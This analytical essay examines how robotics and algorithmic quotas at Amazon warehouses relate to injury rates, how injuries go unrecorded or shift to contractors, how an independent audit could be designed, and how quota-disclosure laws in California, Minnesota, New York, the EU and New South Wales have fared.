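Robots seem to have made severe injuries rarer in Amazon's warehouses and minor ones more common. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, who used annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers between 2016 and 2020. They called an injury severe if the worker missed days of work. Robotic centers had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones than traditional centers.

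This is probably because robots take over long walks and heavy lifting, while the remaining workers repeat a few movements faster. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Some at robotic centers called the job "not physically exhausting", but some reported pick rates two to three times as high as at other centers.

To see what this does to the figures, take a traditional warehouse with 2.6 lost-time and 3.3 light-duty injuries per 100 workers, which were Amazon's averages for 2020, and ignore other injuries. Applying the study's percentages gives:

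| Injuries per 100 workers | Traditional | Robotic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 2.6 | 1.6 | −40% |
| Light-duty | 3.3 | 5.8 | +77% |
| Total | 5.9 | 7.4 | +25% |

An operator that publishes only the first row reports a large improvement, and workers may indeed be better off. The robots prevent about 1.0 lost-time injury and add about 2.5 light-duty ones, so they reduce harm if a lost-time injury is at least 2.4 times as bad as a light-duty one. Whether it is depends on how long the strains last and how much workers mind them, so an auditor should publish both rows.

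The study's annual comparison can't rule out the effects of other differences between the two kinds of warehouse, such as age or the goods they handle. A second comparison deals with some of these. It measures how much more injuries rise at robotic sites than at traditional ones when an ordinary period gives way to a busy one such as Prime Day, then subtracts the result for cuts, fractures and bruises from the result for sprains and strains. If strains rise by 10 at a robotic site and 4 at a traditional one in a busy week, while other injuries rise by 3 and 2, the estimate is (10 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 5 extra strains. Anything that raises all injuries equally at one kind of site cancels out. The researchers found a relative increase in strains at robotic sites during busy periods, which fits the explanation that the pace of work is responsible.

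Other comparisons conflict with the study and with each other. OnLabor, a labor law blog, cites the Strategic Organizing Center's finding that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than other sites. The center counts light-duty injuries as serious, which explains part of the difference. Amazon reports that in 2022 both recordable and lost-time injury rates were lower at its robotic sites. Conditions may have improved after 2020, or sites without robots may handle heavier goods. Neither comparison adjusts for such differences.

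Light-duty injuries are also where Amazon differs most from other companies. In 2023, its warehouses had 5.1 per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry, according to an analysis described in *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024).

### Injuries that stay out of the record

Employers must record injuries that lead to death, loss of consciousness, missed or restricted work, or treatment beyond first aid. Federal rules list 14 kinds of first aid, including cold packs and nonprescription-strength painkillers, so the person who decides how to treat an injured worker also influences whether the injury must be recorded.

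At Amazon, that person often works at the warehouse's own first-aid station, AMCARE. The Senate HELP Committee staff collected findings from the federal safety agency, OSHA, that suggest some stations kept treating injuries that needed a doctor:

- At a Texas warehouse, more than 10% of injuries led to ten or more AMCARE visits. OSHA reviewed 476 injuries there from 2021 and 2022, and Amazon had listed only 7% as recordable.
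- At a warehouse near St. Louis, 8% of the injuries with a follow-up visit in 2023 led to ten or more visits, with an average of 20 to 21.
- In Florida, several workers mentioned a "21-day rule" that delayed referrals to outside doctors for three weeks.
- A New York warehouse failed to record 11 injuries that needed more than first aid in a month and a half.

Under OSHA's guidance, treating the same injury more than once counts as medical care, even if each treatment is only ice. In Texas, about 33 of the 476 cases (7%) were recorded as injuries. If a tenth of the other 443 also needed medical care, the number that should have been recorded would be about 78, more than twice as many.

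A 2022 Amazon training slide appeared to recommend giving injured workers light duty only on the day of the injury. Under federal rules, a restriction that lasts only for that day doesn't make an injury recordable. This is harmless if the worker has recovered by the next morning, but otherwise the worker returns to full duty while still injured, and the injury doesn't appear in the public figures.

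Amazon says there is "no truth to the notion" that it discourages people from reporting injuries or seeking outside treatment. It points out that its internal count includes every small cut and so should be much higher than the recordable count, which is a good reason not to treat the whole gap as concealment. Amazon also calls its recordkeeping violations "one-off clerical errors". The Senate staff found such violations at 20 or more facilities since 2022, which is a lot for isolated errors, although Amazon has more than a thousand sites. OSHA can cite only violations from the previous six months, so it can't easily establish whether there is a longer pattern.

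Amazon may also be missing many of the milder recordable injuries, such as cuts that need stitches. Fanger reports that 95% of Amazon's recorded injuries involved missed work or a job transfer. For private employers in California in 2024, the share was about 66%, based on rates in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Incidence rates of nonfatal occupational injuries and illnesses*. But Amazon's share could also be high because warehouse work causes many strains, or because the company readily offers light duty.

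Workers' own reports of injuries are a check that doesn't depend on the employer. In the University of Illinois Chicago survey, 41% of Amazon warehouse workers said they had been injured there, as did 51% of those with more than three years at the company, according to Fortune. At 7 recordable injuries per 100 workers a year, spread evenly, about 20% of workers would have had one after three years and 30% after five. The survey counted anything a worker regarded as an injury, so part of the gap is injuries that needed only first aid. The researchers recruited workers through social media advertisements, and their funders included a pro-labor nonprofit. Amazon told Fortune that the work was "not a 'study'".

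Poor recording also misdirects inspectors. Suppose one company has 6 injuries per 100 workers and records 90% of them, while another has 8 and records half. Their official rates are 5.4 and 4.0, so an agency that starts with the highest official rates will inspect the safer company first.

### Injuries that move to a contractor

A firm can also lower its rate by hiring another company to do its most dangerous work. In this invented example, a firm moves 400,000 hours of work, with 20 of its 50 cases, to a contractor:

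| | Cases | Hours worked | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, before | 50 | 2,000,000 | 5.0 |
| Firm, after | 30 | 1,600,000 | 3.75 |
| Contractor | 20 | 400,000 | 10.0 |
| Firm and contractor, after | 50 | 2,000,000 | 5.0 |

The firm's rate falls by 25%, although nobody is safer. This isn't risk displacement under the three-part test, because no outsider's expected harm has risen. But it can lead to displacement later, since the firm now has less reason to care whether its deadlines hurt the contractor's staff.

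American recordkeeping rules require a firm that supervises temporary workers from day to day to record their injuries, even if an agency pays them. The firm doesn't have to record injuries to a contractor's workers when the contractor has its own supervisors, even if the firm's software sets the routes and deadlines.

Amazon's deliveries raise this problem. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Health and Safety at Amazon* accuses the company of extreme control over the workdays of drivers employed by its delivery contractors, and describes their injury rates as high. If these drivers worked twice as many hours as the employees at Amazon's own courier sites, and had the average courier's injury rate of 9.7 instead of those employees' 6.3, the combined rate would be (6.3 + 2 × 9.7) ÷ 3, or about 8.6. An auditor would have to get the real hours and injuries from the contractors.

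Some governments are challenging the arrangement itself. New Jersey sued Amazon in August 2026, accusing it of abusing its market power over independent delivery drivers (Claims Journal, *New Jersey Sues Amazon Alleging Poor Pay And Conditions for Drivers*, 2026). A New York City bill would direct major companies to hire employees instead of relying on contract workers (Bristowe, *Early Addition*, 2026). If such a bill led Amazon to employ the drivers, their injuries would enter its records, and its published injury rate could rise without anyone becoming less safe.

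### The steps of an audit

#### List who is exposed and set the boundary

An auditor should list the people who could be harmed before looking at any figures. For a retailer with its own warehouses, the list would include pickers, temporary staff, contractors' drivers and the pedestrians those drivers pass. It should also include former workers, since the most badly injured may have left.

The boundary should then include everyone whose expected harm the operator could change by changing its targets. This rule includes a contractor's drivers if the operator sets their deadlines, but excludes the staff of a supplier that sets its own pace. If the auditor has to leave a group out because nobody has data on it, the report should name the group so that readers don't assume it is safe.

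Each group also needs its own denominator. Hours worked make sense for pickers. For pedestrians, an auditor could count injuries per 10,000 deliveries.

#### Get the expected rate as well as the actual one

A worker's pace doesn't show how much pressure they are under. Two pickers may both handle 250 items an hour, but one is expected to handle 200, while the other is expected to handle 300 and has a written warning. Amazon's Core AI study had data only on pace, so its data could not distinguish between such workers.

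The auditor needs the target rate for each person on each day, along with warnings, breaks and the dates of software changes. For couriers, the equivalent records are the promised and actual delivery times for each order. For content moderators, they are the number of harmful posts each person was assigned and how long they had to review them.

#### Link rates to injuries by person over time

The next step is to follow the same workers from week to week, which separates the effect of speed from differences between workers and reveals the order of events. First-aid records could show, for example, whether a worker's shoulder was sore before the worker was warned for working slowly.

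Outside records can show which injuries an employer did not report. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, compared Michigan employers' reports to OSHA from 2016 to 2018 with records from the state's 134 hospitals. They matched cases by the worker's name, the company, the date and the type of injury.

An auditor can use two lists of injuries to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose an employer lists 60 serious injuries, hospitals list 50, and 30 are on both lists. The hospitals' list contains half of the employer's cases. If it also contains half of all cases, the total is 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100. Together the lists contain 80 different cases, so about 20 are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if the same kinds of injuries tend to appear on both lists.

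Pedestrians are harder to match because the employer may have no record of them. Police and hospitals would need to note whether a rider was making a delivery and for which platform.

#### Vary the pace, or pause the pressure

Even good records leave doubt about what caused the injuries, so an experiment is more convincing. The operator could either lower the expected work rate or pause warnings for slow work at a randomly chosen half of its sites for a year, then compare injuries with those at the other sites. Neither change makes anyone's job more dangerous.

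Such a trial has to be large because recordable injuries are fairly rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given fall in injuries at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many cases at the normal pace:

cases = 7.84 × (1 + 1/q) ÷ (ln q)²

Here q is the injury rate at the slower pace divided by the normal rate. For a 20% fall in the rate, q is 0.8 and the formula gives 354 cases. At 6.5 injuries per 100 workers a year, that takes about 5,450 full-time workers in each group for a year. For a 50% fall, about 750 workers in each group is enough. Randomizing whole sites raises these numbers, because people at one site share managers and equipment.

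Amazon could run a trial of this size, but most warehouse firms could not. A smaller firm could also count first-aid cases. If including them raised the injury count fivefold, the trial would need only a fifth as many workers, but its result would mostly reflect minor injuries.

#### Test each group separately

An average can improve while one group's risk rises. Suppose a warehouse has 900 experienced workers and 100 new ones. After a software change, injuries among experienced workers fall from 45 to 36 a year, while injuries among new workers rise from 10 to 16. The overall rate falls from 5.5 to 5.2 per 100 workers, but new workers are hurt 60% more often than before.

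A rise from 10 to 16 could easily be chance, so the auditor should check whether the same rise appears at other sites. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and the usual 5% threshold, about one will appear affected even if nothing has changed. The auditor should decide in advance which groups to test, and treat any unexpected result as a reason to collect more data.

### Who needs access, and what independence requires

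An auditor needs records of each worker's expected rate, pace, discipline and first aid, from contractors as well as the operator. Workers need to see their own targets and data, because they can spot errors that an outsider would miss. A regulator needs the power to demand records when an operator refuses.

The Senate inquiry shows that auditors cannot always rely on an operator's cooperation. Nearly half of the 285 documents Amazon provided were training materials for first-aid staff. An internal report from October 2020 compared the company's total injury rate with its recordable rate, but Amazon did not provide the total rate for later years when Senate staff asked for it.

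An independent auditor should be able to choose the questions, see the raw data and publish the results without the operator's approval. Access to data isn't enough. Amazon's own teams had far better data than any outsider, but its leaders decided which questions they studied and which trials went ahead. The operator can pay for the audit, but a regulator or a panel that includes workers should choose the auditor, because an auditor who hopes the operator will hire them again has a reason to be lenient.

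Workers also need to be able to speak without their managers finding out. An auditor can arrange interviews away from the site and choose the participants at random, so that managers can't pick them.

### Laws that require disclosure of quotas

Several American states have passed laws that open part of this information to workers. California's AB 701, the first, took effect in January 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. According to the California Labor Commissioner’s Office's *AB 701 LEGISLATIVE REPORT*, it has three main parts:

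- Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and of the penalty for missing it.
- A quota is unlawful if it prevents workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules.
- Workers who believe a quota has violated their rights to breaks or safety can ask for the last 90 days of their own speed data.

In the first year, the office received 168 reports of violations, 93 of which alleged that a quota prevented compliance with safety rules. It wrote to 1,105 employers and got 361 replies, then visited 654 workplaces. AB 701 also requires the office to report on the quotas at warehouses with above-average injury rates, which would give auditors the comparison they most need, between quotas and injury rates. In its first report, the office said these data were not yet available.

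In May 2024, California fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* reports that the state charged $100 for each violation. KQED reported that the case affected nearly 3,000 workers, so the fine was roughly $2,000 per worker. Amazon appealed. Athrappully (2024) cites a workers' advocacy group that counted $7.8 million in fines against five employers, including Amazon, since September 2023.

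The state fined Amazon for failing to give workers written quotas. It did not have to show that the quotas were dangerous, and Amazon could comply by describing them in writing without slowing anyone down.

Amazon again denied having fixed quotas. *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that California's labor commissioner said comparing workers with their coworkers is exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. A quota that depends on coworkers' performance is probably harder for workers to plan around than a fixed one, so exempting it would defeat much of the law's purpose.

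#### Minnesota's injury trigger

Minnesota goes further by requiring the state to investigate when a site's or employer's injury rate is at least 30% above its industry's average (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2024). Employers above that level must also hold monthly safety committee meetings until they have stayed below it for two years. In 2024, the state fined Amazon $10,500 for ergonomic hazards and for not giving workers their quotas in writing. Amazon contested the citations.

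The trigger for an investigation depends on how a site classifies itself. Using the national averages for 2023, the threshold would be 1.3 × 4.8, or about 6.2, for a warehouse and 1.3 × 9.7, or about 12.6, for a courier site. A site with an injury rate of 8 would therefore face an investigation if it were classified as a warehouse, but not as a courier site. The trigger also relies on the employer's own records, which gives companies another reason to leave injuries out.

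#### New York's two laws

New York passed a quota law in 2022 and the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act in 2024. The second law took effect in June 2025. Holmes and Deker, writing for an employers' law firm, say it requires large warehouse employers to set up injury reduction programs and have an ergonomist evaluate the risks. Employers must carry out the experts' recommendations, which could include a slower quota, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Offers Model on Amazon Warehouse Safety if Law Survives*. The law also sets qualifications for on-site medical staff, which may help with the recording problem.

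This comes closest to requiring the kind of audit described here. Its weakness is that the employer hires the expert. A court might also decide that federal safety law preempts it.

Enforcement has been slow. By July 2024, the state had received 28 complaints under the first law, closed five without citations and was still investigating the rest. In October 2026, a coalition of labor and community groups asked the state to investigate Amazon (Teamsters, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations*, 2026). In early November, the state opened an investigation into JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers.

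Members of the Amazon Labor Union had campaigned for this. In Covert's 2026 article for Open Society Foundations, they say that Amazon sidestepped one law and ignored the other, and that little has changed inside. Open Society supports the union's work, so its account is not neutral. The investigation had produced no published findings by early December.

#### Reports to investors

Disclosure to investors seems a poor substitute for these laws. In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to the hospital. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with company filings, found no mention of harm from AI in Amazon's last annual report before the accident or its first one after. Annual reports cover what matters to a company's finances, and an accident that hurts two dozen people may be too small to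 affect Amazon's.

### Duties to assess and reduce the risk

Other measures require operators to look for harm themselves. In December 2024, OSHA and Amazon settled a group of federal cases about ergonomic hazards, and Amazon agreed to ergonomic measures at its warehouses nationwide.

Penalties alone would have put little pressure on Amazon, which made a profit of $36.9 billion in 2023. OSHA's maximum was just over $16,000 for each serious violation, and the Senate staff calculated that the penalties OSHA proposed for more than 50 violations came to less than $300,000. The company-wide measures therefore probably did more for workers than a fine would have, provided that Amazon carried them out and someone checked.

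The European Union's Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organize work through an app or website, such as food delivery platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must evaluate the risks their automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, including accidents and stress, and must not use those systems to put undue pressure on workers. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the expert.

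The directive makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status, but its safety duties cover only those who count as employees. The duties don't cover couriers who are truly self-employed or the pedestrians they might hit. The directive doesn't apply to conventional warehouses.

New South Wales has a broader law, which requires businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that software that allocates work does not put workers' health and safety at risk. They must consider whether the system creates excessive workloads or uses unreasonable measures to track performance. Contractors count as workers under Australian safety law, so the duty still applies when a business gives a job to a contractor. The New South Wales law also provides for union officials to inspect a system when they suspect a breach.

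### Whether the laws have lowered injuries

There is no good evidence yet that any of these measures has reduced injuries. California has had the most time to show results, and its warehouse injury rate did fall after the quota law took effect. In *California Warehouse Industry Worker Injury Rates*, Beckman, Andamel and Harrison (2024) analyzed 3,717 annual records from the state's warehouses and found that the rate peaked at 5.87 per 100 workers in 2021.

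But injuries were falling elsewhere too. Amazon's national warehouse injury rate dropped from 7.6 in 2021 to 6.5 in 2023, including in states without quota laws. Total workplace injuries and illnesses in California fell by 20% between 2022 and 2024, according to CalChamber's *California's Latest Fatal, Non-Fatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses Findings* (2026). Fewer Covid cases probably account for some of that drop.

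Beckman and colleagues also found that less visible injuries, those that led to a job transfer or restricted work, were still above their old level, at 3.21 cases per 100 workers in 2023 compared with 1.84 in 2018. California's warehouses look safer judging by total injuries since 2021, even though the rate of these cases is considerably worse than in 2018.

In New York, by contrast, warehouse injuries rose by 30% from 2022 to 2023, reaching 11.5 per 100 workers, according to NELP, the workers' rights group behind the analysis that Fanger describes. The state's quota law took effect during 2023, so the rise doesn't show that the law failed. The injury reduction law came later, and the European and Australian rules are too new to judge.

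Amazon's injury rate fell by 16% in 2025, the first year of the federal settlement. The rate was already falling, and Amazon also made other changes, so not all of the decline can be attributed to the settlement.

The size limits in the state laws allow a fairer test. A company with a single warehouse is covered if it has 100 workers but not if it has 95, and companies of those sizes are probably similar in other ways. If the law works, injuries should fall more at warehouses just above the limit than at those just below it. Researchers would first have to check whether companies were keeping their staff below 100 to avoid the law.

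### Employers' objections

Employers object that the quota laws are burdensome. One of their lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the laws are "a lot more intrusive" than most workplace safety rules, and another pointed out that written notice is difficult when expectations change from day to day. The second problem is easy to solve, because software that calculates a new target every day can also display it.

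A proper trial costs much more than record matching because it requires workers to slow down. If 5,450 workers slow down by 10% for a year, the operator loses a year's output from 545 people. That is a good argument against requiring every firm to run a trial. Regulators could instead ask the largest operators to run trials and let smaller firms use the results, or begin with a short pause in warnings, which may cost less.

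Trade secrets are another concern, especially where union officials can inspect the software. A delivery platform's method of bundling orders, for instance, may be very valuable to a rival. But an auditor can learn most of what matters from the targets, the pace and the injuries without seeing the code, and injury counts by group don't reveal how the software works. Where the code is needed, for example to check whether past rule-breaking shortens future deadlines, the auditor can examine it under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the answer.

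The strongest objection is that a high injury rate does not prove that quotas are to blame. A judge in Washington State threw out citations against Amazon because the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous. Employers can fairly ask regulators for better evidence before accepting a limit on speed, but employers own the records that could provide it, and only they can vary the pace to test its effect on injuries. An operator that is confident its targets are safe has little to lose from such a test except its cost. If an operator refuses to share its records or test the pace, regulators should give less weight to its objection that the connection is unproven.
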